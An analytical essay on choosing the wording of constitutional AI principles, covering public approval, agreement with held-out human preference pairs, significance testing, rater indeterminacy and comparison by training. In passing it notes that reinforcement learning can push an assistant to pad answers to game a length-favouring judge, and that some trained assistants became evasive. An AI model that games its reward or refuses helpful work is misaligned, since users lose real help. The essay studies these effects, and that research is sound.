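People who approve a wording are approving their own interpretation of it. Someone who reads "discourages and opposes torture" may picture a model refusing to defend torturers and never think of the student's question about the rack. The model may apply the text more literally. Carlsmith suggests that, in a sense, the operative meaning of "ethical" in the constitution is "what Claude thinks it means when generating training data". On that view, drafters know best what they meant, but they can't find out the operative meaning by rereading the text.

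OpenAI's rule about two readers suggests a better way to use human judgement. A drafter could write down the intended verdict on twenty difficult cases, including the rack. For each candidate wording, a colleague who has seen only that wording then judges the same cases. The wording that produces fewer mismatches with the drafter's verdicts conveys the drafter's intention better, at least to people. Repeating the test with the judge in place of the colleagues would show how the model reads each wording. The test can miss cases that the drafter didn't think of.

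The drafter has to record the verdicts before seeing what the model does. Otherwise the drafter can easily decide that whatever the model did was the intention all along, and the wording would pass however the model behaved. The same risk arises when a company revises a published text. If training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable, since the text may well be what was wrong, but the improved match is no evidence that the new wording captures what people wanted.

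Asking the model for its opinion is useful because the model will have to apply the text. If Claude finds a sentence ambiguous, the drafters have learned something about training that a human reader could not have told them. Its approval is weaker evidence, because earlier versions of the constitution shaped the Claude models that commented on the new draft. Claude then uses the finished text to write and rank training data for its successors. If an early model understood "harm" too narrowly, it could approve a wording that fits the narrow reading and produce data that teaches that reading to a later model, which could then approve the wording again. Developers can reduce this risk by asking the model to judge cases and comparing its verdicts with those that people wrote independently. A reviewer model from another company would also help, though models from different companies learn from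 much of the same text and may share the misreading.

### Legitimacy as a reason for a wording

A defender of drafters and public votes could reply that these methods rest on the authority to choose a wording, not the ability to predict behaviour. A law passed by a parliament binds people because the parliament had the authority to pass it, even if experts could have drafted a more effective one. Similarly, a company that is responsible for a model may be entitled to decide the wording of its rules, and people affected by the model may be entitled to a say in that decision. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) considers public input crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate. Bell and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls for the idea that a constitution has to be acceptable to everyone under its authority. On this view, public approval is itself a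 reason to use a wording rather than a measure of its quality, so the charge of circularity does not apply.

This is a good reply, but it supports only the wording that people approved. Anthropic's participants did not vote on the principles used to train the model, and OpenAI's did not see the edits based on their rankings. Bell and colleagues warn against treating their own method's scores as support from stakeholders, who have never seen the principles. They want the people affected to discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone trains a model on it. If legitimacy is the aim, the template that Anthropic rejected had a strong advantage, because it would have shown the judge the public's own sentences.

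Legitimacy also depends on who takes part. Anthropic consulted only US adults. It screened for people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI because unscreened volunteers in its pilots often submitted confused or off-topic statements. Carlsmith thinks elected governments are a better source of democratic authority than focus groups, but adds that even American democracy could not represent everyone these models affect.

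Even a representative vote would often leave the choice between equivalent wordings open. If people regard two versions as the same rule, their consent covers both, and the drafters can use whichever works better in training. If the versions lead to different answers, as they may for the student who asks about the rack, people who approved the words have not yet agreed to either result. To do that, they would need to see each wording with the answers it produces. Neither company's participants saw both, since Anthropic showed them only rules and OpenAI showed them only answers.

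## Scoring wordings against held-out human choices

A person can approve of a rule and still dislike the answers it produces. To find out how a wording works in practice, a developer can take pairs of responses that people have already compared and have a judge compare them again under each candidate wording. The score is the judge's rate of agreement with people:

agreement = pairs on which the judge picks the response people preferred / all pairs

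This method selects the wording with the highest agreement with human choices. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The human choices must be held out, meaning nobody used them to write or adjust the wording. Otherwise a wording could score well by fitting the quirks of those particular pairs.

Suppose most people preferred the plain description of the rack to the one that ends by condemning torture. The wording "most discourages and opposes" would lose a point, while "least endorses" might gain one. The developer doesn't need an opinion on whether assistants should condemn torture, because the people who compared the answers have already given theirs.

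The method is cheap because it involves no training. Testing 20 wordings on 300 pairs takes 6,000 verdicts. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its calls to language models, about 350,000 in total, cost $250.

### Deriving principles from choices

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method that Bell and colleagues used for comparison, also uses this score to find principles in the first place. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state the objective as:

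choose c to maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original human choices, c for a constitution, and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it follows c. The constitution may contain at most n principles, which keeps it short enough to read. The researchers settled on five. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generation.** A language model looks at one pair at a time, with the human choice, and proposes rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
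2. **Clustering.** Software groups rules that are nearly identical.
3. **Subsampling.** The algorithm keeps one rule from each group, at random.
4. **Testing.** A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs. It votes for one of the two responses or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. **Filtering.** The algorithm drops rules that don't help to reproduce the human choices, as well as those relevant to less than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

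The rules in a group are often different wordings of the same idea, and the third step picks one at random before any scoring. A developer who wants to compare wordings should test every rule in the group.

### When the judge already agrees with people

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each compared by four people. They used 65 pairs to derive a constitution and another 65 to test it, and averaged the results of six runs. They also ran the experiment with the labels flipped, so that the response most people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo served as judges.

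| Labels | Judge | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with a constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Original | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |

The constitution greatly increased GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels. A larger test with 324 pairs for each purpose gave a similar result, with GPT-4o matching 61 percent of the labels when given the constitution and 34 percent without it. The improvement depended on comparing the rules with human choices. When the researchers skipped testing and filtering and took rules at random from the groups, agreement on the flipped labels fell from 66 to 41 percent.

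On the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators slightly less often with a constitution than without one, presumably because its training had already given it similar preferences.

Scores against held-out human choices do little to separate wordings of an ordinary training principle, because most such principles ask for things that a judge already favours, such as honesty or less harm. Two wordings of "choose the response that is less harmful" will lead to the same verdict on most pairs, and both will score close to what the judge would score with no principle. In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o would presumably have scored about 73 percent if it had ignored its constitution, which is more than it scored with the constitutions it followed.

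Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the score is most useful when a constitution goes against the judge's own opinions or covers matters on which it has none. A developer can look for such cases in ordinary data by running the judge without a principle, then counting how many of its mistakes each wording corrects and how many correct verdicts each wording spoils. One wording might correct 5 mistakes and spoil 5 correct verdicts, while another corrects 30 and spoils 30. The judge agrees with the human choices equally often under both wordings, but it is hardly using the first.

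### The score belongs to the wording and the judge together

GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same constitutions as GPT-4o but could barely use them on the flipped labels. Findeis and colleagues also gave two Claude models the constitution that did best on the training pairs. On the test pairs, it scored 70 percent with GPT-4o, 59 percent with Claude 3 Opus and 60 percent with Claude 3 Haiku. A developer should therefore score wordings with the judge that will label the training data, and score them again if that judge changes.

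Clifford and colleagues argue that agreement with people always depends on both the constitution and whatever applies it. They compared derived principles with a refined set, in which a language model had rewritten mediocre principles after seeing where they succeeded and failed. Refinement raised agreement from 60.7 to 64.6 percent when a majority vote across the principles decided, but only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent when a language model read the whole list and decided.

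Their explanation is that a language model judge can fill in for vague or missing principles with its own preferences. This hides some of the difference between good and bad wordings. Scoring one principle at a time, and letting the judge answer "not applicable", gives it less opportunity to substitute its own preferences.

Two constitutions can match human choices about equally often and still say different things. Clifford and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to derive one constitution from PRISM, which also records people's choices between responses, and GPT-4o mini to derive another. The constitutions matched people's choices on 65.7 and 66.0 percent of the test pairs, respectively. The first favoured responses that show understanding of the user's concern and attend to relationships, whereas the second included rules about practical cashflow advice and regular maintenance. Neither score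 shows that people chose responses for these reasons.

### Scoring 185 principles one at a time

Kyrychenko and colleagues scored each of their 185 principles separately. They sampled 1,800 conversations from five collections of human choices, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general use. For each principle and conversation, they gave Llama-3-8B the user's message, the principle and two responses in random order, and recorded which response it assigned the higher probability. This produced 333,000 results.

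Average agreement was 57.8 percent. The highest and lowest scores were:

| The judge should choose the response that... | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| helps the user take care of people they are close to ("Close Caregiving") | 62.5% |
| best addresses every need of the user's dear ones ("Holistic Care") | 62.4% |
| helps the people dear to the user ("Prioritize Loved Ones") | 62.2% |
| gives no economic or financial advice | 51.3% |
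| avoids medical advice and any impression of medical expertise | 51.3% |
| is least intended to build a relationship with the user | 51.1% |

Rules about caring for loved ones scored highest, which is odd because one of the collections consists of Reddit answers, including some from forums about physics and baking, where the user's family rarely matters. But the prompt required an answer of A or B, so the judge had to choose even when the principle didn't apply. In those cases, a warm, general principle probably made the judge more likely to pick the kinder or more helpful response, which people also tend to prefer, while a rule against financial advice has no such effect on a question about baking.

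Two other results suggest that the judge's own preferences strongly influenced its choices. Before the main experiment, Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, each with a principle and a response that clearly satisfied it better than the alternative. The judge picked the intended response 90 percent of the time with the matching principle, and 77 percent of the time with a principle written for a different question. The researchers attribute the second figure mostly to principles that happened to fit other questions too, but a judge that already preferred the intended responses would produce the same pattern.

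The other result comes from the helpfulness conversations, where the highest-scoring principle was "Choose the response that provides the better answer", with 68.5 percent agreement. This principle doesn't define "better", so the judge applies its own standard. It beat every more specific principle, which suggests that a wording can score well by leaving the judge's existing preferences unchanged. Choosing by agreement may be fine if those preferences match people's, but it is a poor way to choose a principle meant to change the judge's behaviour.

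The winner also depends on the mix of conversations. "Provides the better answer" led on helpfulness but did not make the top three overall, and three different principles tied for first on harmlessness. Kyrychenko and colleagues gave the three objectives roughly equal weight, which is reasonable for a survey of principles. A developer who uses the overall ranking to pick a wording also accepts that weighting. Although the individual verdicts came from independent people, the weighting is a value judgment about how much helpfulness matters compared with harmlessness.

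The shared-source problem affects agreement with people less than agreement with a model, but it can still occur because these collections of human choices are public and a judge may have been trained on them.

### Why an odds ratio of 1.27 does not mean 27 percent

The finding that positively framed principles agree better with human preferences comes from the same 333,000 verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled each principle positive if it describes what a response should contain and negative if it describes what to avoid. A logistic regression gave an odds ratio of 1.27 in favour of positive framing, which Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret to mean that positive principles are "27% more likely to match human preferences".

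An odds ratio multiplies odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a negatively framed principle agrees with people 56 percent of the time, the calculation is:

odds for the negative principle = 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27

odds for the positive principle = 1.27 × 1.27 = 1.62

probability for the positive principle = 1.62 / (1 + 1.62) = 0.62

(The two factors of 1.27 are equal by coincidence.) Agreement therefore rises from 56 to about 62 percent, an increase of 6 points, or roughly a tenth. A 27 percent increase would have taken it to 71 percent, well above the overall score of any principle in the study.

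Six points is probably still too high as an average. The regression gives each conversation its own starting level, and an odds ratio changes a probability less when that level is far from 50 percent. If the judge already agrees with people 90 percent of the time on a conversation, the same odds ratio raises agreement only to 92 percent.

The result also gives little evidence about the effect of rewording a given principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrate framing with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but their regression compares all the positive principles in the collection with all the negative ones. These often cover different subjects, such as helping the user's family (positive) and withholding financial advice (negative), so the gap between the two groups may come from subject rather than framing.

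Comparing wordings directly would require scores for matched pairs. The collection includes versions of both torture rules, one that "discourages and opposes" torture and one that "does not endorse" it, but the paper gives scores only for principles near the top and bottom of the ranking. Even if it gave both scores, they might be of little use, since few of the 1,800 conversations are likely to involve torture. To compare wordings of a principle with a narrow subject, a developer would have to collect human choices on that subject.

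### How much of a lead is luck

Researchers often report scores on language-model tests as if they were exact (*evalci*, 2026, a software library for comparing such scores). The pairs in a test are a sample of those a judge could encounter, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty and recommends comparing two candidates question by question instead of by their averages.

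For two wordings, this means giving each pair a value of +1 if only the first wording leads to the human choice, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do. Suppose two wordings are equally good and differ in this way on 15 percent of 300 pairs. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between their scores, is then:

SE = √(0.15 / 300) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

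Only 45 pairs decide the comparison. If they split 26 to 19, which could easily happen by chance, one wording leads by 2.3 points. The lead would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Testing the wordings on two separate samples would be even less precise. At an agreement rate of 58 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points.

#### The best of twenty

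The problem grows with the number of candidates, because the developer picks whichever one was luckiest. Suppose all 20 wordings are equally good and any two of them differ on 15 percent of the pairs. The chance difference of 2.2 points between two wordings combines the luck of both, so the separate luck of each has a typical size of 2.2 / √2, or about 1.6 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

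expected lead of the winner = 1.87 × 1.6 ≈ 3 points

A developer who tests 20 equally good wordings on 300 pairs should expect one to look 3 points better than average. Testing more wordings makes the top scorer look even better, even if none of them is an improvement.

More human choices are the remedy, but the number required is large. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, Miller's formula gives:

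n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.02² ≈ 2,900

Halving the gap to 1 point would quadruple this to almost 12,000 pairs.

The top three principles in the ranking by Kyrychenko and colleagues are within 0.3 points of each other, or about five conversations out of 1,800. If two of them differed on 15 percent of the conversations, the standard error would be 0.9 points, three times the gap between first and third place. At that rate, confirming a true gap of 0.3 points would take about 130,000 pairs. The three are close paraphrases, so they may differ on fewer conversations, but even at 5 percent the standard error would be 0.5 points. The ranking therefore gives no reason to prefer "Close Caregiving" to the other two wordings.

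Luck doesn't explain the whole ranking, however. Even if the principles differed from each other on 30 percent of the conversations, the best of 185 equally good ones would lead the average by only about 2.5 points, and "Close Caregiving" leads it by 4.7. The data can distinguish the caring principles from the rule against financial advice, but choosing between equivalent wordings requires distinguishing the caring principles from one another, and the data can't do that.

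#### Getting more out of the same human choices

Some of the 15 percent may be unrelated to the wording. Clifford and colleagues ran the same models on the same principles more than once. When a model treated a principle as applicable in two runs, it favoured the same response only 80.5 percent of the time. Two runs of a single wording could therefore differ on more pairs than the two wordings in the example.

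Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between the noise from rerunning a model and the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the rerun noise, which Wang found was usually larger when models were compared on the same questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models' separate averages must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be detectable. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

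Averaging could help compare wordings in the same way. If rerun noise caused all of the 15 percent, collecting five verdicts per pair under each wording would reduce the number of pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap from 2,900 to about 590. The developer would need about as many verdicts as before but only a fifth as many human choices, which are much harder to obtain. Any differences that persist across reruns would reduce the saving.

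When the judge answers with a single letter, the developer can use the probability it assigns to the response people preferred instead of asking it repeatedly. Miller recommends this wherever the probabilities are available. Kyrychenko and colleagues had the probabilities but recorded only which response had the higher one, so a 51 percent preference counted the same as a 99 percent preference. Using the probabilities themselves would also suit the graded labels of the 2022 training method.

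All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations from about 1,400 people, and choices by the same person are probably correlated. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, in which each question has several paraphrases, by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If the true standard error is twice the calculated one, the developer needs four times as many pairs.

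### Why the winner needs a second test

Once a developer has used a set of human choices to pick a wording, that set is no longer held out. The wording won partly by luck, so its score on that set overstates how well it will do on new pairs. This happens even if nobody looked at the pairs while writing the candidates.

Clifford and colleagues' data show the effect. They selected principles from the same pool in two ways. One method repeatedly added the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. The other took the principles with the best individual records. Averaged over their datasets and models, the results for the unrefined principles were:

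| Selection method | Agreement on training pairs | Agreement on test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add whichever principle most improves the majority vote | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Take the best individual records | 66.8% | 62.7% |

The first method led by 3.7 points on the training pairs but trailed by 1.2 points on the test pairs, and the test difference is within the margin of error. The first method had searched harder for a combination that fitted the training pairs, and its advantage did not carry over. Both methods were choosing sets of principles, but a search through many wordings of one principle can go wrong in the same way.

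A developer therefore needs separate sets of human choices for writing the candidate wordings, choosing between them, and measuring the winner. With 3,500 pairs left after writing, the developer might use 600 to choose one of 20 new wordings and the other 2,900 to compare it with the wording already in use. If all the wordings are equally good, the winner's expected lead in that comparison is zero, however well it scored on the first 600 pairs.

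The developer can use the last set only once. If the developer uses it to pick the best of three finalists, it becomes another selection set, and an unbiased score requires new pairs. The same applies if the winner scores badly and the developer goes back for another candidate.

When the final comparison shows no clear difference, the pairs on which the wordings disagree are still worth reading. The example with 300 pairs has only 45 of these, which the drafters could read in an afternoon. They may find that one wording fails mainly on trivial questions and the other on serious ones, a difference the agreement rate doesn't measure. They will probably also find pairs where they think the judge was right and the original human choice was wrong.

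## What the human choices themselves leave undecided

With enough pairs, a developer can rule out luck as the reason one wording matches people's choices more often than another. The difference may still have nothing to do with the subject of the principle, because people prefer one response to another for many reasons and a label records only which response they picked.

### Rules that fit the choices but that nobody would adopt

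Findeis and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for unwanted reasons behind people's choices. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They selected by hand the principles that described a possible bias and used GPT-4o mini to apply them to more than 13,000 pairs. The table gives each principle's agreement with people's choices on the pairs that GPT-4o mini marked as relevant to it, with the share of relevant pairs in brackets.

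| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2% (80%) | 57.1% (97%) | 57.7% (97%) |
| is more concise and structured | 47.4% (99%) | 42.9% (96%) | 42.7% (95%) |
| contains redundant information | too few pairs | 39.7% (13%) | 35.1% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73.4% (12%) | 62.3% (46%) | 71.6% (18%) |
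| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 58.6% (11%) | 57.1% (11%) | 49.1% (31%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | too few pairs | 40.8% (10%) | 58.0% (46%) |

A developer who chose between the first two rules by agreement on PRISM would adopt the one that favours overlong answers, which scores 15 points higher. Luck can't explain this difference, because the standard error of the 57.7 percent score is only about 0.6 points. The score is also close to the average for the principles in C3AI, although that study used a different judge.

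People probably don't want answers that are too long. GPT-4o mini marked the rule as relevant to 97 percent of the pairs. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them contained an overlong answer, especially in PRISM, whose creators had told the models to keep their responses short. The judge may have picked the longer response each time. When it marked a response as repetitive, people usually preferred the other one. They seem to like longer answers but dislike repetition.

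The preference for numbered lists in AlpacaEval is based on only 79 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. PRISM has more than 1,300 relevant pairs and shows almost the same figure. In AlpacaEval, people chose the overlong answer 52.2 percent of the time, which is within the range of chance.

Ordinary wordings can steer a judge towards longer answers, even though no drafter would propose "overly lengthy" as a principle. For example, the answer about the rack that condemns torture is the plain description with a sentence added. If raters tend to pick longer answers, the wording "most discourages and opposes" will match their choices more often for that reason alone, and the developer may conclude that people want the condemnation.

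Findeis and colleagues suggest removing or rebalancing the choices that fit a known bias. That helps with a bias towards longer answers, but someone has to decide which reasons for choosing an answer were bad. Chatbot Arena users tended to choose answers that took a definitive stance without nuance. That could be a bias towards confident answers, but Findeis and colleagues point out that the raters may have been reacting to models that hedge too much, in which case removing those choices would discard a fair complaint.

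### When groups of people want different things

Agreement with a rule may also depend on which collection of choices is used. In the last row of the table, a rule that puts neutrality ahead of information agreed with 58 percent of the relevant choices in PRISM, which contains many controversial topics, but only 41 percent in Chatbot Arena. The two collections differ in both their topics and their participants, so either difference could explain the gap.

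Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of PRISM participants, each born in a different region. Group A had ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than participants did overall, and group B had ranked Llama-2-7b lower. The researchers took 30 pairs in which group A preferred Mistral and 80 in which group B rejected Llama, and derived constitutions from each set. Group A's constitutions favoured concise responses, while group B's often favoured more detail. A judge using a group's own constitutions matched that group's choices better than a judge without a constitution, but the constitutions did not transfer well to the other group's choices.

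This is weak evidence about what people in either region want. The researchers tested the constitutions on the same pairs they had derived them from, and chose the groups for their unusual preferences. Mistral also won all 30 of group A's pairs, so a rule that described Mistral's style would fit them all, whatever the participants thought of conciseness in general. The comparison does show that one wording can score well with some raters and badly with others.

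An average can hide such a split. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80 percent of people prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A.

Similarly, suppose one wording agrees with 60 percent of the choices in both groups, while another agrees with 80 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, so that both score 60 percent overall. A developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either, but one who wants to avoid a wording that serves some people badly should take the first. Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone claiming to represent people's preferences has to state whose preferences define success. Splitting the raters into ever smaller groups doesn't fully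 solve the problem, because each group then supplies fewer choices and its score becomes less certain.

### Different rules can fit the same choices

Even a single group's choices rarely fit only one rule. Several quite different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Findeis and colleagues apply the idea to constitutions and warn that a principle may reproduce people's choices even if it played no part in them. The two constitutions that Clifford and colleagues derived from PRISM are an example.

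Suppose a developer is comparing "choose the more thorough response" with "choose the longer response". In most collections, thorough responses are also longer, so the two rules select the same response in nearly every pair and their scores are almost equal. Held-out pairs from the same collection won't distinguish the rules, because thoroughness and length are correlated there too.

The two rules give different results when a response is long but says little. Such responses may be rare in the collection and become common in training, because reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards whatever scores well. Padding is an easy way to raise the score under the rule about length, but it should not help under the rule about thoroughness, provided the judge can recognise it. Two wordings that agree equally well with people could therefore produce different assistants.

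A developer can test the rules against each other by writing pairs for which they favor different answers, such as a concise answer and a padded version with the same content, and asking people to choose. This works only for explanations that someone has thought of. Findeis and colleagues also warn that people with bad intentions could pick the explanation that suits them from the many that fit the choices, and use it to make discriminatory claims about a group.

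### When either response would do

Raters often have no preference, but the form requires them to pick a response anyway. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a task may have no single correct response. An ambiguous task doesn't provide enough information to settle on one interpretation, and a vague task doesn't make clear where to draw the line. Choosing the less harmful answer about the rack can be both, because the rater may not know whether a student or a child is asking, and the task doesn't define how much detail counts as harmful.

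Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a judge. In a forced choice, a rater gives one answer. In a response set, the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Their model breaks a forced choice down into what the rater finds reasonable and how the rater picks from it. For a pair of responses, this gives:

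share choosing A = share accepting only A + (share accepting both × share of those who then pick A)

An extended version also allows for errors, such as those of an inattentive rater.

Suppose 55 of 100 people choose the plain description of the rack and 45 choose the one with the condemnation. All 100 may have a firm view, in which case the public is divided. Or 40 may accept only the plain description, 30 may accept only the one with the condemnation, and 30 may be happy with either and split 15 to 15. The count is still 55 to 45, but 70 people accept the plain description and 60 accept the one with the condemnation, so either answer would satisfy a majority.

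Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can infer response sets from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable, such as choose "tie". Without such an instruction, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same forced choices. More raters would make the 55 percent estimate more precise, but would not reveal how many people accept both answers.

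#### The experiment on toxic comments

To find out how much this matters, the researchers used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They wanted a judge whose decisions to allow or remove a comment would match people's. They asked each judge for forced choices and response sets, ten times per comment. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

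An early draft compared five judges. When the assumed share was zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were the most consistent with people's, and it also had the highest ordinary agreement score. When the assumed share was 30 percent, Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent. A developer who relied on the ordinary score would still have picked Claude, whose decisions were 34.5 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral's. In the published version, which covers nine judges and eleven rating tasks, the largest drop in consistency from relying on the ordinary score is 31 percent.

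These losses depend on the 30 percent share assumed for the human raters. Guerdan and colleagues defend that figure as plausible because the two judges that best matched the human ratings had shares of 32 and 44 percent in their own answers. However, the other three judges had shares between 4 and 11 percent, and a model's answers are an uncertain guide to people's. The experiment shows that forced choices can lead to a bad decision when many raters are torn, but it doesn't measure how often raters are torn. Even a small share can matter for other purposes. Raising it from zero to 5 percent doubled the estimated amount of toxic content when the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters accepted that label.

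Guerdan and colleagues compared judges rather than wordings. But the judges varied widely in how they resolved unclear cases, and a new wording could change how a single judge resolves them. The same problem should therefore affect a choice between wordings, although its size is unknown.

### How the worse wording can win

Suppose a test set contains 100 pairs. In 60 of them one response is clearly better, and in the other 40 either would do, but the raters had to pick one. Two wordings match the recorded choices as follows:

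| | Clear pairs (60) | Unclear pairs (40) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording A | 57 | 18 | 75% |
| Wording B | 52 | 26 | 78% |

Wording B wins, although A is right on 95 percent of the pairs that have a right answer and B on only 87 percent. With 100 pairs, B's lead could be luck. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the developer would be more confident in the worse wording.

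B can keep its lead in a large sample only if the raters' choices on the unclear pairs follow some pattern. If they picked at random, each wording would match about half of those choices in the long run. A mild preference for longer responses is enough to produce B's whole lead. Suppose the raters pick the longer response 65 percent of the time. A wording that always leads the judge to the longer response will match 26 of the 40 choices. A wording that does so a third of the time will match 18, if the judge's picks are otherwise unrelated to the raters'.

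Which wording wins also depends on the share of unclear pairs in the test set. Wording A leads by about 8 points on the clear pairs and trails by 20 on the unclear ones, so B wins if more than about 29 percent of the pairs are unclear. Forced choices don't show which pairs are unclear, so whoever assembles the test set can determine the winner without knowing it.

If the raters had given response sets, either verdict would count as correct on the 40 unclear pairs, so A would score 97 percent and B 92 percent.

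A rater who usually picks the longer response in close cases arguably has a slight preference for it, and a developer may reasonably want to use that information. But simple agreement gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. In the example, B's eight extra matches on pairs where raters hardly cared outweigh A's five on pairs where they did care. A developer could ask raters how much better the chosen response is and weight the pairs accordingly. Even then, it would be odd to choose the wording of a principle about harm because it captures a slight preference for length.

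### Does agreement with people assume its own answer?

The criterion amounts to *success by definition* if the developer defines the best wording as the one that agrees most with recorded choices. A rule favouring overlong answers is then better than one favouring concise answers if it agrees with more of those choices. If the target is instead people's considered preferences, the recorded choices are only evidence of those preferences and can be wrong. The developer could show raters the winning rule and ask whether they endorse it, and most would presumably reject a rule that favours "overly lengthy" answers.

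The danger of a *shared source* is smaller because the raters are independent of the drafter, though less so of the judge, whose training may have given it similar tastes. Findeis and colleagues cite research in which AI judges, like people, favoured longer responses and seemed to give length too much weight. That shared taste can raise a wording's score.

The most serious problem for this criterion is a *built-in value choice*. Someone decides whom to ask, how to weight groups that disagree, whether raters may answer "tie", and which reasons to treat as bias. In the examples with two groups and with unclear pairs, one of these decisions alone changed which wording looked better, but readers can't see its effect in the final percentage.

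Even so, human choices can prove a drafter wrong. A drafter who believes that people want an assistant to condemn torture may find that most raters preferred the plain description. The drafter would not have learned this by rereading the principle or asking a colleague who shares the belief.

Better data can also reduce several of the faults. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option where possible, and otherwise collecting response sets. In their simulations, 100 items with both forced choices and response sets were enough to estimate how raters pick between acceptable answers. A judge chosen with this estimate did almost as well as one chosen with complete response sets, so a developer who already has forced choices doesn't have to start again. The method assumes that raters resolve unclear cases in a similar way, which may not be true of groups as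 different as those in PRISM. Response sets may also take raters more effort.

Asking annotators to write down their reasons can help separate rules that fit the same choices. If only the choices were recorded, the annotator's preference for the longer reply to the "flurk" message would count as a vote for length, even if length was not the reason. However, people may not always know why they preferred a response.

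A developer with a limited budget could collect response sets and reasons only for the pairs where the candidate wordings disagree. If raters accept both responses on most of those pairs, their choices give little reason to prefer either wording.

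## Training a model on each wording and comparing evaluation scores

The most direct way to compare two wordings is to train one model on each, keep everything else the same, and give both models the same tests. This evaluates the model people will use, whereas agreement with human choices evaluates only the judge. It also reveals effects that are hard to predict from a judge's verdicts, such as the stock phrases that Bai and colleagues noticed in models they had trained for too long.

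Training a model on each wording is the most expensive criterion, because 20 candidate wordings need at least 20 training runs. Developers can save money by stopping each run early, or by putting each wording in the prompt of an already trained model instead of training on it.

### An early comparison at Anthropic

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a few general principles could replace a longer list of specific ones. Their specific list had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power. The general list had nine principles, all variations on doing what is best for humanity. They chose the general list's exact wording "somewhat arbitrarily" and left improving it to later work.

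One of their comparisons changed only the principles. A language model labelled the same response pairs once under the specific list and once under the general one, and the researchers trained a preference model on each set of labels. They then tested how often each preference model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The specific principles did slightly better on average on nine sets of questions about the traits and related ones, but the general principles did better on two broader tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

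The general principles worked well on the trait questions only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. A developer who compares wordings on a small model to save money may pick one that isn't best for the large model.

Kundu and colleagues also trained complete assistants and measured their harmlessness in two ways. First, crowdworkers compared responses from two assistants, with instructions to penalise evasive answers when both were harmless. An assistant trained on the general principles and on human data about helpfulness did almost as well as one trained on Anthropic's usual principles. A version trained without the helpfulness data became evasive and did worse. Second, a model predicted how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, with no penalty for evasiveness. On this measure, both assistants trained on the general principles appeared safer than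 the usual one, and the evasive version appeared safest.

### Fifty-eight principles against fifteen

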